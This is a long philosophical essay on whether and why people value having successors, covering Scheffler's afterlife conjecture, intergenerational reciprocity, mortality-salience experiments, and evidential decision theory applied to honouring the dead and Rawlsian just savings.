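Even if Scheffler is right about how people would react, their reaction might be a mistake. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, examines how Scheffler moves from the reaction to its justification. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that things matter to people only if they *believe* humanity will survive them. The justificatory dependency thesis is that people have good reason to care about those things only if humanity *will* survive them. Scheffler's conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis.

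Scheffler supposes that people have stopped caring about their activities because they expect humanity to die out. An all-powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future, along with their justified belief in it, or to give them a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. He expects nobody to regard these offers as equally good. For the lexicographer, the drug would raise *q* but leave the dictionary unfinished. Her utility depends on the book being finished, not on her confidence that it will be, so she has every reason to prefer real successors. The example therefore shows that people want successors to exist, but it doesn't settle whether their present activities would be worthless without them.

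Johnston thinks that anyone who answers yes will find it hard to stop there. He would be at least as demoralised by a future in which humans were docile fodder for hungry aliens as by no future at all. So it seems that people need successors who live worthwhile lives. But if a life is worthwhile only when worthwhile lives follow it, the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, so neither are those of the generation before, and so on back to the beginning. Since humanity will end at some point, on this view nobody has ever lived a worthwhile life. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when new investors run out.

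The lexicographer's calculation avoids this result because it adds the value of later people's work to the value of her own. In a Ponzi scheme, later value acts more like a multiplier, so a single zero at the end reduces everything before it to zero. Johnston avoids the result by pointing to goods that do not depend on successors, such as conversation, music, raising children and helping people in distress now. These are counterexamples to the claim that nothing would matter without a future. They leave the afterlife conjecture largely intact, since it concerned many activities, not all, and Johnston grants that many long-term plans presuppose a human future.

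Simone de Beauvoir held a related view that does not require successors to succeed. As Altshuler explains it, she thought that every completed project is a "point of departure" that other people are free to build on or ignore, and that it has meaning because they could take it up. On this view, work on an abandoned dictionary was still meaningful, provided that there were people free to continue it. Altshuler raises an objection in the spirit of Thomas Nagel, asking why somebody else's commitment would make the work meaningful if the lexicographer's own does not. He replies that Beauvoir was describing what commitment to a project involves, which is wanting others to be able to take it up. That explains why the lexicographer hopes for successors, but it does not quantify how much their existence is worth to her.

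### Do successors matter more than the living?

Scheffler also compares universal infertility, which would be a global catastrophe, with the fact that everyone now alive will be dead before long, about which world leaders hold no crisis meetings. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival or that of the people they love.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that this compares the wrong things. In the infertility scenario, the people now alive still die, so what seems catastrophic is the loss of everybody, present and future. We cannot infer from that reaction which loss is worse. Hiller imagines a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. All the fruit together is worth 110 to him, the oranges alone are worth 100, and having no fruit is worth 0 because he would die.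 Losing the apples reduces the value of what he has by 10, and then losing the oranges reduces it by 100. It does not follow that oranges are more valuable, because the value of having both is not the sum of two separate values, and the apples alone might also have been worth 100.

A fairer test would offer people a choice between the world as it is and one in which everyone now alive lives on indefinitely but has no successors. Hiller suspects that many would choose to live on, though he regards this as a question for social scientists. Johnston imagines instead that you can save everyone you love from a bomb that will go off in an hour, but only if humanity ends once they have all died natural deaths. After adjusting the case so that both sides contain similar numbers of people, he admits he does not know what he would choose.

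In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler explains why people take their own mortality so calmly. They chose their projects knowing that they would die, and many of those projects involve passing something on because a single life is too short to complete them. A closer parallel to the doomsday scenario would be immortals who suddenly learn that they will die. An immortal who had set out to record the extinction of every star would presumably be devastated.

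These objections defeat the comparison, but the lexicographer doesn't need it. She can't live indefinitely, so she only needs to know how much she values successors *given* that she will die. Hiller considers a reply of this kind and says that it misses Scheffler's purpose, which was to uncover people's deepest values. He is right about Scheffler's purpose, but the lexicographer has a different one, which is to decide what to do this year.

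Altshuler also argues that people want successors because they want to leave traces of themselves, which he thinks amounts to wanting to survive. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is connections between mental states, and that these come in degrees. Death breaks the direct connections, but other people may still have thoughts that the dead person's work influenced. On this view, successors who read the lexicographer's entries give her a faint kind of survival. Those who reject Parfit's metaphysics may still recognise the motive. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau argued in 1961 that secular people replace belief in personal immortality with attempts to leave lasting works behind, and that nuclear war would destroy this source of meaning.

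If that is her motive, it changes which outcomes receive the 40. A better dictionary by strangers who never saw her notes would serve the language just as well, but it would contain nothing of hers. In his later chapter, Altshuler accepts that Scheffler would be right to deny that people care about future generations *only* for the sake of their own immortality. People might also want to live on because they care about those who will be there.

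### What successors can give the living

Wolf and Frankfurt took Scheffler's cases to show that people have self-regarding reasons to want successors. Johnston points out that such reasons may extend only a few generations ahead, so a disaster after that would not affect them. Relying on self-interest also faces an older difficulty, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the pure intergenerational problem. Suppose that generations do not overlap, and that each can give up 1 to make the next better off by 3. If they all do so, every generation after the first gains 2 overall. But when a generation chooses, it already has whatever its predecessors left, and its successors can neither reward nor punish it. It is better off by 1 if it gives nothing, whatever the others do, so self-interested generations all give nothing.

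The problem assumes that later people have nothing to offer earlier ones. Three models of direct reciprocity deny this, and they disagree about what the benefit is and when the living receive it. (Reciprocity might also be indirect, running through a third generation.)

On the economic model, people alive today benefit from the *expectation* that they will have successors. Companies pay for research because they expect future customers, and governments borrow because they expect future taxpayers. The builders of the Channel Tunnel spent £9.5 billion between 1988 and 1994 and employed more than 15,000 people. The company behind it held a 55-year concession, later extended to 99 years, and paid its first dividend in 2009. Many of the passengers whose fares would repay the investment were not yet born when the workers were paid.

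The benefit can pass between generations that never meet. If astronomers discovered that the sun would explode in 2100, middle-aged people in 2070 would struggle to get long-term credit and would have little reason to honour debts their predecessors left them. Someone considering a bond in 2040 could foresee this and would spend the money instead. People therefore have an economic interest in leaving their successors well enough off to continue what the living have begun, a standard that the model's defender calls transgenerational sufficiency. The duty to meet this standard holds only while doing so costs the living no more than they gain from it.

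The axiological model also places the benefit in the present, but the benefit is meaning. As Scheffler suggested, expecting successors makes current projects worth pursuing. On the diachronic model, successors benefit people after their deaths by fulfilling their posthumous interests. This model requires a theory of well-being that allows such benefits, and it gives no reason to people who care little about what happens after they die.

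The defender of the economic model doubts that meaning alone could support duties of reciprocity, because people have other motives for working. A cancer researcher may care about the cause, but she also has a salary, problems she enjoys solving, and the respect of colleagues. Suppose aliens secretly make humanity infertile and tell only her, threatening to kill her if she reveals it within a year. She has lost the cause, but she might well keep working for the other rewards. Then the news gets out. Investors withdraw their money to spend it while they can, her salary disappears, and people come to see her as wasting resources on a private hobby, so she stops. Because she had already lost the cause before the news broke, the defender concludes that the economic loss does more to make her stop. If most people can do without the meaning that successors provide, that meaning is too small a benefit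 to ground an extensive duty to reciprocate.

The example shows that people can have reasons to continue a project after its long-term purpose has gone, but it is weaker evidence that meaning matters little. The researcher keeps her colleagues' respect in the first stage only because they still believe in the cause. A person might also stay in a job for the salary even if she thought losing its purpose was the worst thing that had ever happened to her.

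A difficulty for the economic model is that living people benefit from an expectation, so a convincing falsehood would benefit them just as much for as long as they believed it. A single household or company also has little effect on the expectation when it restrains itself. In Gardiner's problem, suppose that giving up 1 unit for the next generation also secures a present benefit of *r*. The generation as a whole then gains from giving if *r* is greater than 1. But each member enjoys the benefit whether or not she contributes, so she can still leave the sacrifice to her contemporaries.

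### Reminders of death and the wish for a legacy

Altshuler and Morgenthau both suppose that people care about successors partly because they know they will die. Psychologists have tried to test this by reminding people of death and observing how generous they become. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2012) predicted in *It's Only a Matter of Time* that such reminders would reverse the usual tendency to give less to people in the future than to people now.

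In the first of two experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future*, 54 students read a news article about either a fatal aircraft accident or a Russian mathematician. They then entered a lottery for $1,000 and could pledge part of any winnings to a charity. The researchers told some students that the charity met immediate needs and others that it made lasting improvements for future communities. Students who had read about the accident pledged an average of $236 if the charity was future-oriented and $40 if it was present-oriented. Those who had read about the mathematician favoured the present-oriented charity.

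In the second experiment, 71 people imagined themselves as vice-president of an energy company that had discovered an efficient new energy source. They decided how much to use now and how much to allocate to others, or to their own organisation in the future. Those who had read about the death gave more to future recipients than to present ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, their generosity was related to how connected they felt to the recipients. Wade-Benzoni describes acting for future generations as potentially "a dramatic form of self-interest", because a legacy offers symbolic immortality.

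The difference in pledges is large, but each of the four groups in the first experiment had only thirteen or fourteen people if the researchers divided the students evenly. No direct replication of either experiment appears to have been published. *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism* tested the same idea by asking people to write about death, visiting the dentist or buying groceries. Those who wrote about death gave more priority to future generations than the grocery group did, but not significantly more than the dentist group. The effect might therefore come from thinking about something unpleasant. Writing about death also made people rate environmental goals as less important than the grocery group did, which fits poorly with a general concern for posterity.

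The wider literature gives more grounds for caution about what reminders of death lead people to do. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce a classic effect from 1994, with or without the original authors' help. Researchers also failed to reproduce a finding that people value future rewards more after thinking about death than after thinking about dental surgery. However, in *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed across 22 laboratories and 3,447 people that such reminders do bring death-related thoughts to mind. This effect was strongest when there was no delay before the measurement.

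*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed more than 600 studies and found signs of a real effect in some, although most studies were too small and many of the effects may be spurious. It advises future researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, even a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 240 people, more than four times the number in the lottery experiment. The 2012 results are a reason to run a larger study, but it would be unwise to put much weight on the $236 figure.

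Some experiments prompt people to think about their legacy directly, without reminding them of death. Zaval and colleagues (2015) found that such a prompt increased people's donations to an environmental charity and strengthened their intentions to help the environment. In *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*, Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni found that a short reflection task on legacy led people to allocate more wealth to collective causes, when they would otherwise have thought mainly of their families. These results support the claim that a wish for a legacy can make people more generous to successors, but they do not show that fear of death causes that wish.

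The wish can take different forms. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* distinguishes wanting to be remembered as a good person from wanting to have a good effect on posterity. It also raises the possibility that legacy motives favour future members of one's own group, since people tend to picture their successors as belonging to it. Psychologists also study a disposition that need not involve a legacy, which *IIB and Mental Well Being* (2025) describes as the belief that all future people deserve equal moral concern, however distant in time. To find out whether she wants to be remembered, the lexicographer could imagine that her successors finish the dictionary and leave her name off it. That outcome is still worth the full 40 to her if she cares only about the language and its speakers, but if she wants readers to remember her, it is worth less,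 and she needs a higher chance of success for the year's work to be worthwhile.

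## Evidential decision theory and one's own conduct as news about successors

In the lexicographer's calculation, the decision theories agree because her choice is no evidence about what her successors will do. In their own families, people often do treat their conduct as evidence of what their children will do. A man who has neglected his father's grave may find it hard to believe that his children will look after his own. If his conduct is evidence of theirs, tending his father's grave would be good news about the future care of his own, even if his children never see him do it. Such news counts in favour of an act under evidential decision theory (EDT) but not under causal decision theory (CDT).

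### What honouring costs and what it indicates

Suppose the nephew has planted a small wood and wants his children to leave it standing after he dies. Keeping his aunt's orchard would leave him worse off by 10, mostly because he would forgo the builder's money, and the survival of the wood is worth 100 to him. His credence that his children will honour his wish is 0.6 if he honours his aunt's and 0.4 if he does not. For simplicity, suppose also that he gives her wish no weight for its own sake.

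EDT, keeping the orchard: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

EDT, selling it: 0.4 × 100 = 40

A follower of EDT keeps the orchard because his choice can be news about what his children will do, which he does not yet know. The aunt's trust in him could not give him this reason, because he already knew that she had left him the house.

To apply CDT, he has to ask why the two credences differ. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.2 gap arises because children copy what they see, and the other 0.05 comes from things he and his children share whatever he does, such as a family temperament. If *p* is the chance that they would spare the wood after seeing him sell, selling is worth 100*p* and keeping is worth 100(*p* + 0.15) − 10, or 100*p* + 5. A follower of CDT therefore keeps the orchard too, but by a margin of 5 instead of 10. The remaining 0.05 is worth 5 as news, which by itself would not make up for the 10 he gives up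 by keeping the orchard.

The break-even gap is the cost divided by the value of being honoured, here 10/100 = 0.1. A follower of EDT keeps the orchard if the whole gap is larger than 0.1, and a follower of CDT keeps it if the part of the gap he causes is larger than 0.1. They disagree only when 0.1 falls between the whole gap and the part he causes, as it would if copying accounted for just 0.05 of the 0.2. Someone who says she visits her mother's grave so that her daughter will one day visit hers is probably relying on ordinary influence, which is a reason to visit under CDT too.

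Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* distinguishes improving the world from giving oneself good news about it. Keeping the orchard adds 20 to the nephew's prospects before costs, of which 15 is improvement and 5 is only news. Proposals for a contract between generations, or for a trade with the dead, rely much more heavily on news than this.

### Screening off

The nephew's figures could arise without any copying. Suppose that one family in ten always honours the wishes of its dead and one in ten never does. In the other eight, each member honours them with probability 0.5, independently of the rest. Half of all heirs then honour a wish (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5), and in 30% of cases both an heir and his child do (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25). The chance that the child honours a wish is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if the heir did and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if he did not.

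Now the nephew learns from some old letters that his is one of the eight mixed families. His children's chance of sparing the wood is 0.5 whatever he does, so keeping the orchard is worth 40 and selling it is worth 50. A follower of EDT now sells. This is an example of screening off, in which learning a further fact removes the evidence that one event gave about another. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives the example of wet grass, which is no sign of rain to someone who knows that a sprinkler has watered it.

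Most people already know a good deal about their upbringing and something about their motives. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this second kind of knowledge to defend EDT, in an argument now known as the tickle defence. If a shared temperament affects the nephew's choice by making him feel loyal, he can notice the feeling before he acts. He has then already learned whatever the feeling indicates about his children, and he learns nothing more by acting on it. In the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer, a smoker who notices her craving has likewise already learned the bad news, so she may as well smoke.

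The defence assumes that people are aware of all their motives, which is a strong assumption about anyone deciding what to do with a dead relative's land. It also leaves some evidence in place. If his children will decide by the same reasoning as he does, his conclusion is the evidence of what they will do, and he won't have it until he finishes reasoning.

How much one choice can reveal also depends on how many other heirs he knows about. Suppose he has no idea how common it is for heirs to honour such wishes, and regards every share from none to all as equally likely. If he learns that one heir honoured them, he should put the chance that the next one will at 2/3. If he learns that the heir did not, he should put it at 1/3. If he counts himself as the first heir and his child as the next, the gap between these probabilities is 1/3, well above break-even. But if he already knows what *n*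 other heirs did, the gap shrinks to 1/(*n* + 3), which is 0.1 for seven others and 0.01 for ninety-seven.

This calculation treats the nephew and his children as random draws from a single population, so he has to decide which one. His choice corresponded to a gap of 0.2 across all the families in the earlier example, but to no gap within his own kind of family. Under EDT, he should in principle use his credence given everything he knows, including why he would be keeping the orchard. Oesterheld's rule is that an act done only for a certain reason gives the agent no evidence about people who don't know or care about that reason. If most heirs who keep faith do so out of affection or habit, and the nephew would do it because of a calculation about news, his choice is mainly evidence about the few other people who make such calculations, and his children may not be among them.

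The nephew also can't choose the class to suit himself, for example by adopting the rule that everyone honours the dead except men with a good offer from a builder. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who hopes that everyone will settle on a policy of cooperating unless their name is Dennis. Every other player could make the same exception for their own name. If the nephew reasons his way to an exception, that is some evidence that his children will find one when a timber merchant makes them an offer.

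### The deterministic twin

People who think that an agent can control things she does not cause often argue from a case in which the correlation between her choice and those things cannot be screened off. Someone copies a deterministic program that wants money only for itself, then runs the original and the copy far apart in identical simulated rooms. Each can either award the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and neither can affect the other's choice. Whatever its twin does, each program gets a thousand dollars more by taking the thousand, so under CDT it should take it.

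Two identical programs with identical inputs must make the same choice, so either both get a million dollars or both get a thousand. If each room has a whiteboard, whatever one twin writes on its board will also appear on the other's. Neither twin could make the boards differ, however clever it was and even if it were offered ten million dollars to do so. According to this argument, each twin for practical purposes decides what the other does.

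According to the argument, CDT also miscalculates the expected payoffs. Suppose a twin using CDT starts out 99% confident that the other will take the thousand. Holding that credence fixed, it values awarding the million at 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 and taking the thousand at 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Yet if it awards the million, it is certain to receive a million, so it should not expect only $10,000.

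The same reasoning applies to the past. If the twins were copied on Monday and choose on Friday, Monday's program had already fixed what both would do. A twin can't change what happened on Monday, but its choice on Friday settles what Monday's program was always going to produce. This relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Given compatibilism, settling the past in this sense is no stranger than settling a future that the past had already fixed.

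A defender of CDT can accept all of these facts and still deny that matching amounts to control, since two accurate clocks agree without either controlling the other. This reply is fair about control, but it does not explain why a program should plan as if it might get an outcome it knows is impossible. The case is therefore a serious problem for CDT. It gives EDT no special advantage, because a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) also awards the million, reasoning that both twins run the same procedure.

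An agent's successors are much less like the agent than twins are like each other, yet the nephew needs a gap a hundred times as large as the twins do. For the twins, a gap of 0.001 would be enough to make awarding the million the better news, because a million is a thousand times the cost. Some differences between the nephew and his children hardly matter. Oesterheld allows that near-copies may differ in basketball skill, or read their instructions in different fonts, as long as the differences do not affect how they reason. But the children will decide decades later, about timber rather than building land, with debts and spouses of their own. They will also know what their father did with the orchard, whereas he has to choose without knowing what they will do. Even a light showing one twin that the other had already chosen might make it reason differently. Any effect of the father's example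 on the children is causal influence, which CDT already takes into account.

### Adding up weak correlations

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for cooperation based on the idea that people who reason alike will reach the same conclusion. In Oesterheld's simplified version of his game, twenty players each write C or D on a card without consulting one another. Writing C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and writing D gives the writer $5. Each player gets $38 if all write C and $5 if all write D, but a player gets $5 more by writing D than by writing C, whatever the others do. Hofstadter held that perfectly rational players should treat the choice like an arithmetic problem, since reason will lead them all to the same answer.

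The players do not have to be perfectly rational for this to work. Suppose that writing C raises a player's credence that each of the others will write C by *g*. The news is then worth 19 × $2 × *g* = $38*g*, which exceeds $5 when *g* is above about 0.13. With a thousand other players, the threshold falls to 0.0025.

Oesterheld applies this to the inhabitants of a universe too large for most of them to meet. He supposes that 99.99% of them make decisions unrelated to ours. If a billion remain, and our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators. He thinks the idea has little application on Earth, where there are far fewer agents and people can usually win each other's cooperation by ordinary means.

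Evidence that ten million strangers are slightly more likely to honour their dead doesn't help the nephew, because only his own children can save his wood. Such evidence adds up only for someone who values the result in every case, as the lexicographer might. Suppose she knows that nobody will ever finish her dictionary, so a year's work on it is worth −5. A thousand later scholars will each decide whether to record some other dying language, and she values each record at 10. If doing the work raises her credence that each of them will do so by 0.001, that news is worth 1,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 10. Under EDT the year's work is then worth 5, so she should do it even though she is certain that nobody will finish the dictionary.

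That verdict depends on a figure nobody could measure. She also uses the same guess a thousand times, so an error in it would not average out. If the true gap is 0.0001, the news is worth 1 and she should spend the year with her grandchildren.

Some of the scholars might even tend to choose the opposite of what she chooses. Oesterheld replies that a large group can contain only so much opposition, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. He expresses the limit as a covariance, a measure of how far two choices vary together. When *n* people each choose between cooperating and not, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which for a thousand people is about −0.00025. This rules out strong opposition throughout the group, but the choices could still be almost unconnected.

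What agents know about each other also matters. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predicting the players tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will write D. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she writes D. The others have heard similar forecasts and do the same, and nearly everyone ends up poorer than if the postal worker had said nothing. Oesterheld's remedy is updateless choice, which means following the policy that was best before one learned which situation one is in. People who consider their successors when making decisions seldom need this remedy, because nobody can tell them what those successors will do.

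### Managing the news

If family temperament accounted for the nephew's whole gap of 0.2, and he could not screen it off, a follower of EDT in his place would give up 10 to think better of his children, even though doing so would not improve them. Lewis had this in mind when he objected that EDT recommends managing the news, and he added that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational".

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it. Philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take, and some theories, such as FDT and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, recommend one box for reasons unrelated to news. Under Meacham's theory, an agent does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life. To show that EDT is at fault, Isaacs and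 Levinstein need a case where it gives plainly foolish advice that its rivals do not give.

In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

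If John is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident of torture when he sees a red light. If he is someone who does, he may have rigged this light himself, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. Over the two rounds, a non-payer sees an average of 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so 90% of red lights come after tails. A payer sees 1.89 and 0.29, so the share falls to about 86.7%. Torture is so much worse than losing a dollar that a follower of EDT pays. But the coin has already landed, and the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only adds red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture, so followers of CDT and FDT keep the dollar.

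Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each of her attacks. It would be silly for her to pay for some false alarms as well, just to make each warning less depressing. EDT would not recommend buying them in advance, but once she received a warning, learning that she had bought them would be good news. John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

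The tickle defence does not help, because the evidence comes from what John does and not from any feeling that precedes it. A more technical reply is that when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that rule, which few philosophers accept, paying makes no difference to his credence. Isaacs and Levinstein rule out this reply by having a second coin determine whether the bright or the dim light comes first, so that no two of his experiences are alike. The 86.7% figure comes from that version. They concede that EDT would probably recommend a different act if it also required an act to look best to someone already certain of doing it, but they are arguing against the classic theory.

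The nephew's position is better than John's in one respect. Heirs who keep faith see their own wishes honoured more often, at least on his figures, while payers gain nothing. So John's case does not directly refute EDT's advice about the orchard, but it does undermine the principle behind it, that an act's being good news is in itself a reason to do it. The nephew's better record does not restore that principle, since people who abstain in the smoking case also get less cancer.

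An agent who follows EDT may also pay to remain ignorant. Suppose a solicitor holds a sealed letter in which the nephew's children have stated what they will do with the wood. If the orchard's owner reads it, he will learn nothing more about them from his own choice, so he will sell the orchard. If he doesn't read it, he will keep the orchard. Suppose also that the figures of 0.6 and 0.4 hold however an heir reaches his decision. Leaving the letter sealed is then worth 50 to the owner and opening it is worth 40, so he would pay up to 10 to keep it sealed. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar case with Newcomb's boxes and find it less damaging than John's. In the Newcomb case, the payment at least prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake.

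### Do people treat their own choices as evidence?

When Hofstadter played a version of his game with friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Their explanations, which Oesterheld reproduces, contain little superrationality. One cooperated because he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closest, because he used his own mind as evidence about the others. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time and, assuming that everyone was thinking as he was, inferred that a third of the others would cooperate. But he then chose as CDT recommends. He held that estimate fixed, worked out that defecting paid about three times as much, and defected.

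Social projection is psychologists' term for people's tendency to expect others to respond as they do. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012), in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, propose that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others will respond to the situation in the same way. They designed a modified prisoner's dilemma to test this against rival explanations, and report that the results of three studies support projection alone. They also defend such reasoning as rational. A player who has not yet chosen does not know what people in general do, so her own choice is a clue, and she can expect her partner to be more likely to cooperate if she does. This holds even though, as they note, once strangers have chosen independently, their choices are uncorrelated across pairs of players. The nephew's estimate from a single heir had the same basis, and here too the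 effect would shrink as the player learned more about other people.

An earlier study by Fischer (2009) found that people cooperated more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they thought their opponent was more likely to make the same choice as they did. This fits the projection hypothesis, but the correlation could also arise if people decided first and then adjusted their expectations to justify their choice.

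In a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 97% of players defected when told that the other player had defected, and 84% defected when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% defected when told nothing. Since players preferred to defect in either case, they might have been expected to do so without knowing the other's choice. A wish to return favours can't explain this, as it would make people most generous after hearing that the other player had cooperated. Oesterheld observes that one would expect this pattern from people who treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, because that evidence loses its value once they know what the other did. The usual explanation is that people facing uncertainty may simply fail to think through each possibility. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

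These players were guessing about strangers choosing at about the same time and under the same rules. An heir knows his children far better, so he learns less about them from his own choice, and he can also influence them by example. To test for the evidential motive among heirs, an experimenter would have to hide each person's choice from his successors and see whether he still paid to honour the dead.

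## A contract between generations chosen for its news value

The nephew could only guess how much his own choice revealed about other people's. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined people who don't have to guess, because they assume that every generation lives by the principles they choose. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that these people should choose by EDT, and that this solves several problems Rawls left open about justice between generations.

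### Why would anyone behind the veil save?

Rawls asked which principles for political institutions people behind a veil of ignorance would agree on. They are rational and look after their own interests, but they do not know their wealth, their talents or what they value in life, so none of them can tailor the principles to suit herself. According to Rawls, the principles they would choose are the just ones.

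The parties must decide how much each generation should invest for later ones instead of consuming. Some utilitarian models imply very high rates of saving. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, cites one by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which people should save at least two thirds of everything they produce. Rawls hoped for a less demanding answer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, his just savings principle requires people to save only until just institutions are secure, and then to maintain those institutions.

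Rawls assumed that the parties to the contract all belong to one generation but do not know which. He thought that an assembly of everyone who will ever live would "stretch fantasy too far". D. Clayton Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, found this limit somewhat arbitrary, since an assembly of everyone now alive is already a fantasy.

On this assumption, the parties seem to have no reason to save. They do better to keep everything, whatever their predecessors did, as in Gardiner's problem, where each generation can give up 1 to make the next better off by 3. Rawls saw this, observing that "either earlier generations have saved or they have not". Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, compares the parties' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Their situation is also very like Newcomb's problem, with the predecessors' savings in place of the money in the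 opaque box.

### Earlier repairs

In 1971 Rawls answered that the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English, who had studied with him, objected in 1977 that this assumed the answer he wanted. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* describes two more of her objections. The first was that Rawls had not said how much the heads of families care, so they might be willing to starve to send their children to college, or only to buy a cheaper car. The second was that he could not explain why people without children should save.

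Rawls later dropped the family ties. He proposed instead that the parties must choose a principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. A party who hopes to have inherited something must then be willing to leave something. Mogensen finds it unclear how this condition would work. If the parties may consider only the rate they would *most* like their predecessors to have followed, they will have to choose a very high one. Who is born also depends on what earlier people did. Parties who are glad to be alive might therefore want their predecessors to have saved in exactly the way that led to their own births, and then any actual history of saving would count as just.

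English had suggested something similar. She wrote that the parties should assume that other generations also save according to just principles, and that saving would then not be against their interests. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* reads her as placing people from different generations behind the veil together, but Gustafsson and Mogensen think she may have been reasoning evidentially without saying so. Their reading better explains her "then", because a follower of CDT who assumes that others have saved would still do better to consume her inheritance than to save.

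The earliest generation to save poses a further problem, since it gives without having received anything. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, compares two schedules. Every generation has 2 if none saves, while if all save, the first has 1, the second 3, and all later ones 5. Maximin, the cautious rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, favours no saving. Picchio argues that the parties should use maximax, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best, because they cannot estimate their chance of being first, could gain a lot, and could bear the worst result. This is a reasonable case for taking the gamble, but in each of his schedules all generations behave alike. He therefore takes for granted the link between the parties' choice and their predecessors' conduct, which a self-interested party needs explained.

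### Case One: working out that one is first

Gustafsson and Mogensen think the worst problem arises when the choice of principles affects who will exist. In their Case One, the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and bring into existence a second generation that will live much better than the first ever could.

Put the members of the first generation behind the veil, and suppose that they regard themselves as *causing* whichever principle governs their society. Each can reason as follows:

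1. Whether the second generation exists depends causally on what we choose.
2. Whether I exist does not depend on what we choose, since I am already here choosing.
3. Therefore I do not belong to the second generation, or to any later one.

Now that she knows she is in the first generation, the veil no longer makes her impartial, and she votes to consume everything. Rawls's later condition does not stop her, because the first generation has no predecessors whose conduct she might wish had been different.

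Gustafsson and Mogensen argue against forbidding the parties to consider principles that would reveal their position. They say the veil exists to hide facts that would distinguish a party from other people. If the parties choose to leave no descendants, everyone who ever lives belongs to the first generation, so knowing this gives nobody an advantage. Gustafsson and Mogensen also address the objection that humanity had no first generation because our ancestors became human gradually. They answer that a blurred boundary does not show that there was no first generation to which justice applied, and that a theory of justice should cover possible societies that had one.

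Their own solution changes what the parties believe about their choice. On what they call the Evidential View, the parties regard their agreement to a principle only as evidence that it governs society, not as the cause. Premise 1 is then false, so the argument fails.

The argument doesn't work if it is restated in terms of evidence instead of causes. A party's choice gives her evidence about whether the second generation exists, but not about whether she exists, because she is already certain of that. It doesn't follow that she is outside the second generation. What a person has evidence about depends on how she thinks of it, whereas what causally depends on her does not. For example, someone can have evidence about a masked man without realising that it is evidence about his father, even if the masked man is his father.

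A party who chooses to leave no descendants can conclude that she is probably in the first generation, while one who chooses to save may be in the second, where life is much better. Under EDT, a party compares these two pieces of news and may well prefer the news that comes with saving. A party who followed CDT would be indifferent between all the principles, since on the Evidential View none of them would affect her life. Gustafsson and Mogensen therefore need both the Evidential View and EDT.

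The same change makes it possible to imagine a contract among everyone who ever lives. If the parties' choice only reveals who exists, it cannot remove any of them. This avoids the usual objection that an assembly cannot coherently choose an option that would mean some of its members had never existed.

### From full compliance to saving

Case One concerns whether there will be a next generation. The Evidential View also helps with the simpler question of why the parties should save if their successors will exist in any case. Rawls was describing a perfectly just society, so he had the parties assume full compliance: everyone obeys the principles the parties choose. Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that this assumption also covers the past. When the parties choose a principle that requires saving, they get evidence that it is the just principle. Since they assume that just principles have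 always governed their society, they can conclude that their predecessors saved for them.

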